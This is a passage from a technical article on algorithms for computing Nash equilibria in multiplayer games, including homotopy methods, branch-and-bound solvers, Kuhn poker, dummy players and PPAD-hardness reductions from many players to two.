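which falls from 1 at b = 1 to 0.707 at b = 0. At b = 1/2 it is 0.866, whereas a straight line between the two ends would pass through 0.854.

A program can follow the curve by predicting and correcting:

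1. At b = 1 the curve has a slope of 1/4, so one long step to b = 0 predicts p = 3/4.
2. The program replaces the product qr by its linear approximation near the current point and solves the resulting linear equation. This is Newton's method, and it gives p = 17/24, or 0.70833.
3. A second correction gives 577/816, which is about a millionth away from 1/√2.

Each correction produces rational numbers, but the equilibrium is irrational, so the program has to stop at a chosen tolerance. It takes many short steps on a more complicated path, because the corrections after a long step might lead to a path to a different equilibrium.

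The linear approximation in the second step turns the In/Out game into a polymatrix game. Govindan and Wilson based another method, iterated polymatrix approximation, on this observation. It solves a sequence of polymatrix games.

The equal bonuses make the arithmetic easy but would not work in practice, because the paths of all seven equilibria meet at b = 1 and the program would have no rule for choosing one. If the bonuses for In are unequal, the player with the smallest one drops out first, and the path ends where the other two enter. The path also ends at a pure equilibrium if some or all of the unequal bonuses are for Out. The global Newton method started in this way therefore finds three of the seven equilibria and never the symmetric one.

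Simplicial subdivision was the standard method for games with many players before 2003. It divides the space of mixed strategies into small cells and approximates the problem by a linear one within each cell. The program can follow the resulting path exactly, but that path only approximates the true one. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of strategies and with the required accuracy. In *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, McKelvey and McLennan (1996) described these methods as the n-player counterpart of the two-player Lemke–Howson algorithm.

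A different curve starts from complete randomness. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, players choose better strategies more often but not always, and a number λ sets how strongly they respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and as λ grows without limit the curve approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the In/Out game, the symmetric curve is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p²))).

The method gives p = 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.58 at λ = 1, 0.68 at λ = 10 and 0.704 at λ = 100. As λ grows, p approaches its value at the symmetric equilibrium that the global Newton method misses, but no finite λ reaches it exactly.

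### Searching the whole space

A complete algorithm always finds an equilibrium if it runs long enough. The fastest recent complete algorithms for games with many players use general optimisation software that relies on spatial branch-and-bound. The software divides the space of possible probabilities into boxes, discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium, and splits the rest into smaller boxes.

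In the In/Out game, one box contains every case where all three players enter with probability at most 0.7. In this box, qr is at most 0.49, so the payoff from In is at least 0.02 and each player would enter for certain. That contradicts the limit of 0.7, so the box contains no equilibrium. The software rules out boxes like this with linear programs. It replaces the product qr with a new variable w and requires w ≤ 0.7q and w ≤ 0.7r, along with other linear constraints that hold everywhere in the box. If the linear program has no solution, the original equations have none in the box. Smaller boxes give tighter constraints.

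Ganzfried (2020), in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, extended the two-player mixed-integer program, which has a 0-or-1 variable for each pure strategy, by adding variables for products of probabilities. A product of three probabilities can then be written as one probability times the variable for the product of the other two, so no equation has a degree higher than two. Ganzfried used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver that had just become able to handle such problems. The tests ran on a laptop processor, using games with random payoffs and a limit of 900 seconds per game.

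| Players | Strategies per player | Average time in seconds | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 | None |
| 3 | 5 | 0.86 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 1.35 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 0.12 | None |
| 5 | 3 | 608 | 58% |

The best earlier complete algorithm, Berg and Sandholm's exclusion method, also rules out regions of the strategy space. On similar hardware it took 26 seconds on average to solve games with three players and three strategies each, and it solved no game with three players and five strategies each within the time limit.

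Games with independent random payoffs are an easy test, however, because most large ones have a pure equilibrium, whatever the number of players. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, found that several families from GAMUT are easy for the same reason. Scanning all pure profiles for the one closest to equilibrium took at most two seconds in games with up to six players and six strategies. Only one of the five families they examined consistently produced games with nontrivial equilibria. They ran their main tests on that family, whose games have random payoffs on a network of players.

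Their algorithm drops the switches. For each pure strategy, it multiplies the probability by the strategy's shortfall against the best response. All these products are zero at an equilibrium, so the solver minimises the largest of them. If it stops early with a largest product of ϖ, no player can gain more than ϖ times their number of strategies by deviating. A local optimiser first finds a starting point where the largest product is small, which lets the branch-and-bound stage discard most boxes quickly.

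The algorithm solved all 96 test games, the largest of which had six players. With a limit of one hour per game, the older program with switches failed on 77, and another complete method from 2023 failed on 76. A gradient-based method called ADIDAS also returned an answer for every game, but its errors were usually larger and it is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

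Games in extensive form are harder because the players' moves depend on hidden information. The standard small test is three-player Kuhn poker. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a four-card deck. There is one betting round, with one-chip bets and no raises. The game tree has 601 nodes.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, also replaced the switches with products that must equal zero. On random normal-form games with three players and six strategies, this cut the average time from 18.9 seconds to 7.0. For Kuhn poker he worked directly on the game tree, using the probabilities of sequences of moves as unknowns. After he removed some clearly bad moves, such as folding an ace when facing a bet, the solver took 2.47 seconds to find an equilibrium in which any gain from deviating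 was below 10⁻¹⁶. With those moves left in, it did not solve the game in 24 hours.

Ganzfried also tried the methods in Gambit on the reduced game. He stopped the global Newton method and iterated polymatrix approximation, for which Gambit first converts the game to normal form, when they had not finished after ten minutes. Only the logit method found a solution. It took 43 seconds, and a player could gain about 0.00002 chips by deviating from that solution. On the full game, the logit method returned an answer after two and a half minutes.

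Player 3 wins 0.042 chips per hand in one of the reduced game's two solutions and 0.048 in the other. As in Nash and Shapley's game, computing one equilibrium doesn't determine what a player can expect to win, even though the payoffs add up to zero.

The full game became solvable in June 2026. The 2025 program set no finite limits on the shortfalls or on the multipliers, which are variables that measure the value of reaching each decision, so the solver had no good linear limits for the products that contain these variables. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, proved limits that exclude no equilibrium strategies. For example, a shortfall cannot exceed the range of the payoffs, which is 6 chips in this game, from −2 to 4.

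He tried eight combinations of limits, and the solver solved the full game with each one, in 0.6 to 16.3 seconds. Without limits, it found nothing in 300 seconds. Tighter limits did not always help. The fastest run limited only the multipliers, and adding the limit of 6 on the shortfalls produced the slowest run. Each time comes from a single run on one game, so the results don't show how much the limits would help on other games.

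These solvers work with rounded numbers, so even the complete ones return a very accurate approximation rather than a proof in exact arithmetic. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) divides the methods for such games into exact ones that do not scale and scalable ones that may not converge.

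## Does a dummy player, or a player fixed as chance, reduce the number of players?

The exact methods for two players have no equally good counterpart for three, so a user with a three-player game may want to turn it into a two-player one. Adding a dummy player, who has only one strategy and a payoff that balances the sum of the others' payoffs, increases the number of players. Fixing a player as chance means that the program holds an existing player's mixed strategy constant, so the others face it as a random event. This leaves a smaller game, but an equilibrium of that game need not be part of any equilibrium of the original.

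### Adding a dummy player

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple would like to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. If both go to the opera, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both go to the football, these payoffs are swapped, and if they go to different places, both get 0. To make the game zero-sum, we add a dummy player who has nothing to decide and whose payoff brings the total in each cell to zero. Each cell below shows the payoffs of player 1, player 2 and the dummy.

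| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Football | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −3 |

Without the dummy, the game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses Opera with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses it with probability 1/3, which makes each willing to mix. With the dummy, the game has the same three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 | Dummy |
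|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Opera | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Both choose Football | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Opera with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |

If we add a dummy to any n-player game, the original players' payoffs do not change, so they have the same best responses as before. The dummy has only one strategy, so it cannot gain by switching. A set of strategies is therefore an equilibrium of the new game exactly when the original players' strategies form an equilibrium of the old one. The dummy's payoffs don't affect this argument and serve only to make the total zero.

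The device therefore turns an n-player general-sum game into an (n+1)-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this extra player in the 1940s to bring general-sum games into their theory of zero-sum ones. In *Reducibility Among Equilibrium Problems*, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) call the step from r players to r + 1 trivial. They write that before their work, researchers knew only that the problems for two, three and more players might form an infinite hierarchy.

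Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games. If a program could solve every three-player zero-sum game quickly, we could use it to solve every two-player general-sum game quickly by adding a dummy player, running the program and deleting the dummy from the answer.

The construction does not generally work in reverse. In any three-player zero-sum game, player 3's payoff is minus the sum of the other two, so the table needs only two numbers per cell, like a bimatrix game. But player 3's choice still affects the other players' payoffs, so we can delete player 3 only when that player has a single strategy.

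No shortcut of this kind works for Nash's three-player poker game. The game is zero-sum and its only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, whereas any two-player version with rational payoffs would have a rational equilibrium. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* (2010) does reduce games to two players, but for approximate equilibria.

### What zero-sum means with three players

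In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives player 1 the same payoff, which game theorists call the value of the game. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and write u for player 1's payoff. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y. The second holds because y′ is a best response to x′, and player 2 does best by minimizing player 1's payoff. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequalities, so all these payoffs are equal. Therefore x′ is also a best response to y, and y is also a best response to x′. This makes (x′, y) an equilibrium too, so any equilibrium strategy of player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of player 2.

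The second inequality fails in Battle of the Sexes with a dummy, because player 2 no longer gains whatever player 1 loses. Player 1's equilibrium payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3, so the game has no single value. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and player 2 the second, they go to different places and both get 0. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses a version of this game to make the same point. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does, but there is no such guarantee in three-player games, even zero-sum ones.

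Correlation between the players also starts to matter. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal may coordinate the players, and no player gains by committing in advance to a strategy that ignores it. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) points out that in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' strategies still form an equilibrium if each plays their own independently. In Battle of the Sexes, which is not zero-sum, the couple could toss a coin and both go where it sends them, averaging 3/2 each. If each tosses a separate coin instead, player 1 averages 3/4 and could get 1 by always choosing Opera, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

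Even the correlated version can be hard to compute in games that move between states over many rounds. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) embeds two-player general-sum games of this type in three-player zero-sum ones. Finding coarse correlated equilibria in which play depends only on the current state is therefore PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game.

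An equilibrium strategy can still do well without a guarantee. Ganzfried and his colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, which has infinitely many equilibria. They chose the strategy that does best in the worst case when the opponents follow other equilibria from a known family. Their program played against ten programs from a university class, in all groups of three and all seating orders, with 3,000 hands per match. It won about 281,000 chips in total, compared with 254,000 for the best class program. The test covered one small game and one set of opponents, so it provides little evidence about larger games or stronger opponents.

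### Fixing a player as chance

Suppose that player 3 plays strategy k with probability zₖ and that we hold these probabilities constant. If player 1 gets aᵢⱼₖ when the three players choose i, j and k, we can average over player 3's choices:

a′ᵢⱼ = Σₖ zₖaᵢⱼₖ.

The same average gives player 2's payoffs. The result is an ordinary bimatrix game, so support enumeration and Lemke–Howson both apply.

If (x, y, z) is an equilibrium of the full game, then (x, y) is an equilibrium of the game with player 3 fixed at z. When player 3 plays z, players 1 and 2 face the same payoffs in both games, so neither can gain by deviating in the fixed game.

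Conversely, if (x, y) is an equilibrium of the smaller game, then (x, y, z) is an equilibrium of the full game exactly when z is a best response to x and y. Solving the smaller game does not guarantee this, because that game depends on player 3's probabilities but not on player 3's payoffs.

Game theorists have made these facts into axioms. Under the consistency principle, which Crescenzi (2025) describes in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, if some players commit to their part of a solution and leave, the others' strategies must still solve the remaining game. Converse consistency requires that if a set of strategies solves every smaller game formed by removing players in this way, it also solves the full game. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*, showed that these two properties characterise Nash equilibrium when combined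 with one-person rationality, which requires a player who is alone in a game to choose a best strategy. In a three-player game, the smaller games include the one in which player 3 is alone and the others' strategies are fixed, so a program that solves only the game between players 1 and 2 doesn't check whether player 3's strategy is a best response.

### A test on the In/Out game

In the three-player In/Out game, a player whose rivals enter with probabilities q and r expects 1 − 2qr from entering and 0 from staying out. If we fix player 3 to enter with probability 0.6, the average payoffs of players 1 and 2 are:

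| | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| In | −0.2, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Out | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player enters and the other stays out. In the third, both enter with probability 5/6. Player 3 would not play 0.6 against any of them:

- If only one rival enters, player 3 gets 1 by entering, but only 0.6 on average by entering with probability 0.6.
- If both rivals enter with probability 5/6, the chance that both are in is 25/36. Entering then gives player 3 an expected payoff of −7/18, so staying out is better.

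None of the three equilibria extends to the full game. Players 1 and 2 cannot gain by deviating, but player 3 could gain 0.4 in the first two cases and about 0.23 in the third.

The same calculation works for every probability r that player 3 enters. The pairs below give the entry probabilities of players 1 and 2.

| Player 3's probability r | Equilibria of the two-player game | Equilibria that extend |
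|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | (1, 1) | None |
| 1/2 | (1, q) for any q, and (p, 1) for any p | (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/(2r), 1/(2r)) | Only (1/√2, 1/√2), when r = 1/√2 |
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) | All three |

Few values of r work because Player 3 is willing to mix only when the product of the rivals' probabilities is exactly 1/2. The last column contains all seven equilibria of the In/Out game. A program that guessed r at random would almost certainly miss all four values, and one that tried every multiple of 0.01 would find 0, 1/2 and 1 but miss 1/√2. If the program treats r as an unknown, the equations again contain products of unknowns, and it is back to solving the three-player game. Guessing is harder in larger games because the program must guess nine probabilities for a player with ten strategies.

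### Fixing the player again at a best response

One fix is to replace player 3's strategy with a best response to the solution of the smaller game, solve again, and repeat. If player 3's strategy stops changing, the result is an equilibrium, because player 3 is playing a best response and the other two are in equilibrium given that strategy.

In the In/Out game this works quickly. From r = 0.6, player 3 switches to In or Out, depending on which of the three equilibria the program found, and does not switch again in the next round. But if player 3 always switches to a pure strategy, the procedure can reach only equilibria in which player 3 does not mix. It cannot find the symmetric equilibrium or the two in which player 3 enters with probability 1/2, unless it starts there.

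Some games have no equilibrium in which player 3 plays a pure strategy, and on those games the procedure never stops. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 by matching player 3, and player 3 wins 1 by differing from player 1, so these two play Matching Pennies. Player 2 wins 1 by matching player 1 and affects nobody else's payoff.

| Round | Player 3 fixed at | Equilibrium of players 1 and 2 | Player 3's best response |
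|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Both heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Both tails | Heads |
| 3 | Heads | Both heads | Tails |

The third round repeats the first, and the cycle goes on forever. In every equilibrium of this game, players 1 and 3 each choose heads with probability 1/2.

Players could instead respond to the average of the others' past choices, a method called fictitious play. The averages of players 1 and 3 then settle at 1/2, but in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, Lloyd Shapley constructed general-sum games in which fictitious play never settles. Ganzfried and colleagues describe a similar limitation of methods that researchers applied to the last stage of a poker tournament. If these methods converge, they reach an equilibrium, and they came very close to one in that game, but nobody has proved that they converge in general.

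### When fixing a player is safe

Fixing a player's strategy loses nothing when the player has no decision to make. A dummy has only one strategy, so there is nothing to average. A shuffled deck or a die has no payoffs, so its fixed strategy does not have to be a best response.

Fixing is also exact for a player with a strictly dominant strategy, one that gives a higher payoff than any other strategy whatever the rivals do. The player's other strategies are all strictly dominated, and Crescenzi notes that deleting such strategies leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. For example, if player 3 in the In/Out game gets a bonus of more than 1 for entering, In is strictly dominant. We can then fix r = 1, and all three equilibria of the resulting two-player game extend to the full game.

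If we know a strategy that player 3 uses in some equilibrium and fix it, at least one equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full game when combined with that strategy. The program may still find a different one. In the coin game, player 3's equilibrium strategy is to choose heads with probability 1/2. Player 1 then gets 1/2 from either side, so both players choosing heads is an equilibrium of the smaller game, but player 3 would respond by switching to tails. The program therefore has to compare the payoffs of player 3's strategies against each solution it finds, which takes little time.

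If player 3 is instead a machine that follows a published rule and cannot change it, the two-player game obtained by fixing that rule describes exactly how the others should play.

### How good an approximation fixing gives

A program that needs only an ε-equilibrium can start from any fixed strategy and correct it afterwards. Briest and colleagues give such a method for adding one player to a game, and Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha found a similar one independently. For three players, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

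1. Fix player 3 at any pure strategy s.
2. Find an α-equilibrium of the resulting two-player game.
3. Let player 3 play s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and a best response to the other two with probability 1 − θ.

Players 1 and 2 can each gain at most α when player 3 plays s and at most 1 otherwise, so their expected gain is at most θα + (1 − θ), which equals θ. Player 3 loses nothing when playing the best response and at most 1 when playing s, so player 3 can also gain at most θ.

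The coin game shows that the bound can be tight. If we fix player 3 at heads, the other two choose heads, which is an exact equilibrium of the smaller game, so α = 0. Player 3 then plays heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. The other two players are still playing best responses, but player 3 wins half the time and would win every time by choosing tails.

Fixing one player therefore guarantees only ε = 1/2 for three players, even with an exact two-player solver. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) uses this step to turn its two-player guarantee of 1/3 into 3/5 for three players and 5/7 for four, plus an arbitrarily small amount. The best known guarantee for three players already equals the 1/2 limit, and it comes from a direct method that an automated framework discovered together with a large language model.

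The guarantee α gets weaker (larger) with every player we add. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, show that each use of the step raises 1/(1 − α) by exactly 1. For m players, the guarantee is therefore 1 − 1/(m − c), where c depends only on the starting algorithm. For ten players, it is 8/9 if we start with a perfect two-player solver (c = 1) and 9/10 if we start with only a single player's best response, so better two-player algorithms can hardly help when there are many players.

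Tang and colleagues avoid the limit by adjusting all players' strategies together instead of adding players one at a time. For any fixed σ below about 1.5867 and large enough m, their algorithm guarantees 1 − σ/m, which also approaches 1 as m grows.

### Releasing the fixed players one at a time

Fixing players can lead to an exact equilibrium if the program later releases them in the right way. Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller each published such a method in 1971, Rosenmüller in *On a Generalization of the Lemke–Howson Algorithm to Noncooperative N-Person Games*. According to *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria*, the two worked independently, and their methods were the first for finding equilibria of games with any number of players.

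At the start, every player except player 1 is fixed at one pure strategy, and player 1 plays a best response. The program then releases the other players in order, so at stage k players 1 to k are free and the rest stay at their original pure strategies. Herings and Peeters explain that the equilibrium of each smaller game serves as the starting point for the next. In a three-player game, stage 2 is the Lemke–Howson algorithm on the bimatrix game created by fixing player 3.

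The program gradually shifts the newly released player's probability away from the fixed strategy, while the players it released earlier adjust so that they always play best responses. In the procedure that cycled, the released player instead jumped to a best response. The new player may keep some probability on the fixed strategy even if that strategy is not a best response, but may use other strategies only if those are best responses. The stage ends when the fixed strategy becomes a best response or its probability reaches zero. In both cases the new player is also playing a best response.

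In the coin game, we fix players 2 and 3 at heads. Player 1's best response is heads, and heads is already a best response for player 2. When the program releases player 3, that player's probability of heads falls from 1 to 1/2, which makes player 1 willing to switch. Player 1's probability of heads then falls from 1 to 1/2, which makes heads a best response for player 3 again. The program has reached an equilibrium in two steps.

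The path of a stage can also lead back to a point where the new player plays the fixed strategy with certainty. This point is a different equilibrium of the smaller game, and the program has to return to the earlier stage and continue from there. This happens in the In/Out game if we give player 2 an extra 1/2 for entering, make player 3 always lose 1 by entering, and fix player 2 at Out and player 3 at In. The last column shows the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 enter.

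| Step | Free players | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Player 1 plays the best response, In | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Out is already a best response for player 2 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 enters less often | (1, 0, 3/4) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 2 starts to enter | (1, 2/3, 3/4) |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 returns to In as the others enter less often | (3/4, 1/2, 1) |
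| 6 | 1, 2 | Player 1 stops entering | (0, 1/2, 1) |
| 7 | 1, 2 | Player 2 enters for certain | (0, 1, 1) |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 enters less often | (0, 1, 1/2) |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 1 enters again | (1, 1, 1/2) |
| 10 | 1, 2, 3 | Player 3 stops entering | (1, 1, 0) |

Step 5 leads to another equilibrium of the game with player 3 fixed at In. Steps 6 and 7 follow a Lemke–Howson path in that two-player game to its third equilibrium. Releasing player 3 from there leads to an equilibrium of the full game. The solution is obvious here because Out is strictly dominant for player 3, but in other games the program may also have to move back and forth between stages.

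The method always ends, for the same reason Lemke–Howson does. In a nondegenerate game, each equilibrium of a smaller game that the method reaches has two paths, one into the game with fewer free players and one into the game with more. Only the starting point and the equilibria of the full game have a single path, so the method ends at an equilibrium of the full game.

The method still faces the difficulty of a third player. The smaller games provide a starting point, but the last stage follows a path through the full game, and that path can be curved. In step 5, for example, the entry probabilities of players 1 and 2 are 3/(4r) and 1/(2r), where r is player 3's probability. Herings and Peeters therefore consider the original procedures unsuitable for direct computation. Garcia, Lemke and Lüthi developed an implementable version in 1973, and van der Laan, Talman and van der Heijden developed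 a more efficient one in 1987, but both compute only approximate equilibria. The exact algebraic version by Fargier and colleagues also handles degenerate games.

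## How can a game with many players be turned into a two-player game?

A reduction, unlike fixing a player as chance, translates the whole game, including every player's payoffs, into a two-player game, and can turn any solution of that game back into a solution of the original. Such a reduction exists for ε-equilibria, and a program can carry it out in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table and the number of digits in ε, without guessing any player's strategy. In practice, the two-player game is so large that solving the original directly is much faster.

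### Why the translation must be approximate

Nash's poker game has only an irrational equilibrium, and so does the much smaller game below, whose payoffs come from Gambit's *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies*. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks Left or Right, and player 3 picks strategy 1 or 2.

| | Left, 1 | Right, 1 | Left, 2 | Right, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
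| Top | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

Whatever player 3 does, player 1 prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, while player 2 prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom, so both must mix. If player 3 plays strategy 1 with probability r, the others are indifferent when Top has probability (3 − 2r)/(4 − r) and Left has probability (2 − r)/(3 + r). Player 3 would then prefer strategy 2 if r = 1 and strategy 1 if r = 0, so player 3 must mix too. Player 3 is indifferent only when 2r² + 23r − 9 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√601 − 23)/4, or about 0.379.

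A two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium, and converting that equilibrium back with ordinary arithmetic gives a rational result. If the original game has only irrational equilibria, the result can't be one of them, so the reduction can only give an ε-equilibrium.

The proofs use a slightly stricter standard called an ε-well-supported equilibrium. Every pure strategy that a player uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best one, so players may not use a bad strategy even rarely. Daskalakis and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one with a larger ε. With three players and payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.0001 becomes about 0.09.

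Irrational numbers are an obstacle only in the last step, from three players to two. In *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium*, Uriel Feige and Inbal Talgam-Cohen credit V. Bubelis's *On equilibria in finite games* (1979) with a reduction from any number of players to three that preserves exact equilibria. They say this reduction relies heavily on the products of probabilities in three-player payoffs, which two-player payoffs lack.

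### Probabilities as players in a network

In 2005, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, who do not cite Bubelis, reduced games with many players to games with four, using a method that later work built on. They first translate the game into a network of many players, each with two strategies, 0 and 1, and a payoff that depends on at most three others. The probability that a network player plays 1 is a number between 0 and 1, so the network can store the probabilities of the original game and calculate with them.

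The calculations use gadgets, small groups of players whose payoffs force one probability to equal some function of others. The simplest gadget makes p₂ equal to min(αp₁, 1) for a chosen constant α. It has an input player v₁, an output player v₂ and a go-between w, with these payoffs:

- If w plays 0, w gets α when v₁ plays 1 and nothing otherwise.
- If w plays 1, w gets 1 when v₂ plays 1 and nothing otherwise.
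- v₂ gets 1 for playing differently from w.

The go-between thus compares αp₁ with p₂. Suppose that α = 1/2 and p₁ = 0.6, so p₂ should be 0.3.

| If p₂ were | w expects from 0 | w expects from 1 | w plays | v₂ then plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0, so p₂ would be 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1, so p₂ would be 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Each half the time | Either |

Only the last row is consistent. If α is 2 instead, w expects 1.2 from playing 0 and at most 1 from playing 1. So w plays 0, v₂ plays 1, and p₂ = 1, which is the smaller of 1.2 and 1. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, the output can be off by at most ε, because a larger gap would leave w with only one acceptable strategy. The payoffs of v₁ do not depend on this gadget, so v₁ can be an input to many gadgets, although a player can be the output of only one.

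Sums and products need one more input player. If w gets 1 for playing 0 when both v₁ and v₂ play 1, w expects p₁p₂ from playing 0, and the output player's probability is p₁p₂ in equilibrium. If w instead gets 1 for each input that plays 1, the output is p₁ + p₂, up to a maximum of 1. A gadget for the larger of two numbers has one player play 0 or 1 depending on which input is larger, then uses products to select that input. If the inputs are equal, the comparison can come out either way, but both choices give the same number.

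In the three-player In/Out game, for example, the payoffs −1, 0 and 1 first become 0, 1/2 and 1. If a player's rivals enter with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the network adds the probabilities of the three combinations in which entering gives a payoff of 1. The expected payoff of In is therefore 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 for Out.

The network then uses these payoffs to set the players' probabilities. For each original player, one network player always plays 1 and represents the total probability. Others divide this total among the strategies, each deciding how much goes to the next strategy and how much to the earlier ones. If the next strategy's payoff is lower than the best payoff among the earlier ones, it gets nothing. If its payoff is higher, the earlier ones get nothing. If they tie, any division is allowed. In equilibrium, the probabilities therefore satisfy the best-response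 condition for the original game.

Because the gadgets multiply exactly, the solutions can be very complicated numbers. Ten squarings in a row turn a probability x into x¹⁰²⁴. Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe how to push x down when x¹⁰²⁴ is above 1/2 and up when it is below, so that in every equilibrium x is the 1,024th root of 1/2.

### One player for many

The next step replaces the network players with a few representatives. Each representative stands for a group of N network players, and in a pure strategy it picks one player from its group and one strategy for that player. When the representatives together pick a network player and everyone who affects that player's payoff, the representative who picked that player receives the payoff.

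If each group has 100 members and the picks are evenly spread, the three other representatives pick the right members about one time in a million. This multiplies the payoffs of both strategies by the same small factor, so it doesn't affect which strategy is better. To read off the result, suppose a representative picks network player 7 and strategy 0 with probability 0.004, and network player 7 and strategy 1 with probability 0.006. Player 7 then plays strategy 1 with probability 0.006/0.010 = 0.6.

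A representative would still prefer to pick network players with high payoffs and ignore the rest. To prevent this, Goldberg and Papadimitriou pair up the representatives and make each pair play Matching Pennies. They number the members of each group from 1 to N. If both representatives in a pair pick players with the same number, the pursuer wins a large payoff M from the evader.

Suppose that the pursuer hardly ever picked number 7. The evader would then pick 7 instead of some number that the pursuer picks often. The pursuer would do better to pick that avoided number less and others more, so the two could not be in equilibrium. With M = N², when picks are evenly spread, each number gives the pursuer an average payoff of N, which is 100 in a group of 100, whereas the network payoffs never exceed 1. The stakes do not depend on which strategy a representative picks for the network player,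 so the network payoffs alone determine that choice.

The gadget for sums or products determines how many representatives the method needs. The payoff of w depends jointly on two inputs and the output, and a representative can pick only one network player at a time, so w, the two inputs and the output need four representatives. For a general network in which each player has at most three neighbours, the method needs eight. Goldberg and Papadimitriou reduced this to four by using the structure of the gadgets. The translation preserves exact equilibria.

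### From four players to three, and then to two

Daskalakis and colleagues used this method in September 2005 to show that finding a Nash equilibrium in a four-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. They conjectured that three-player games were just as hard but that two-player games might be easy. Two teams then independently proved the three-player conjecture.

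Daskalakis and Papadimitriou redesigned the gadget for sums in *Three-Player Games Are Hard* (2005) so that no go-between has to watch three players at once. To add a and b, their gadget creates a player a′ who plays 1 with probability a/8. A player b′ with three strategies plays 1 with probability b/8 and the third strategy with probability (a + b)/8. One go-between compares a′ and b′ to enforce the sum, and a last gadget multiplies (a + b)/8 by 8. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the three probabilities are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075, and the output is 0.6.

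The new gadget is less accurate, with an error of up to 25ε. The first two probabilities can each be off by ε and the third by 3ε. Multiplying by 8 raises the third error to 24ε, and the last gadget adds another ε. Goldberg rejoined Daskalakis and Papadimitriou for the 2009 journal version, which gives a polynomial reduction from any fixed number of players to three.

Chen and Deng (2005), in *3-Nash is PPAD-Complete*, kept the earlier gadgets but noticed that w's payoff depends on the two inputs only when w plays 0, and on the output only when w plays 1, so the output can share a representative with one of the inputs. They also needed a Matching Pennies game for three players. Player 1 wins the stake by matching either of the others, player 2 loses it by matching either of the others, and player 3 wins it by matching player 2. In the only equilibrium, every player mixes evenly over their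 choices.

This translation is only approximate, because the payoffs of w's two strategies now depend on different picks by the representatives. If those picks are slightly uneven, the two payoffs are multiplied by slightly different factors. Chen and Deng kept the difference small by making the stakes exponentially large. Stakes of that size still have only polynomially many digits, so the translation remains fast.

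Daskalakis and Papadimitriou wrote that there seemed to be "absolutely no way" to extend their construction to two players. The next report in the same electronic series, Chen and Deng's *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (2005), proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete too.

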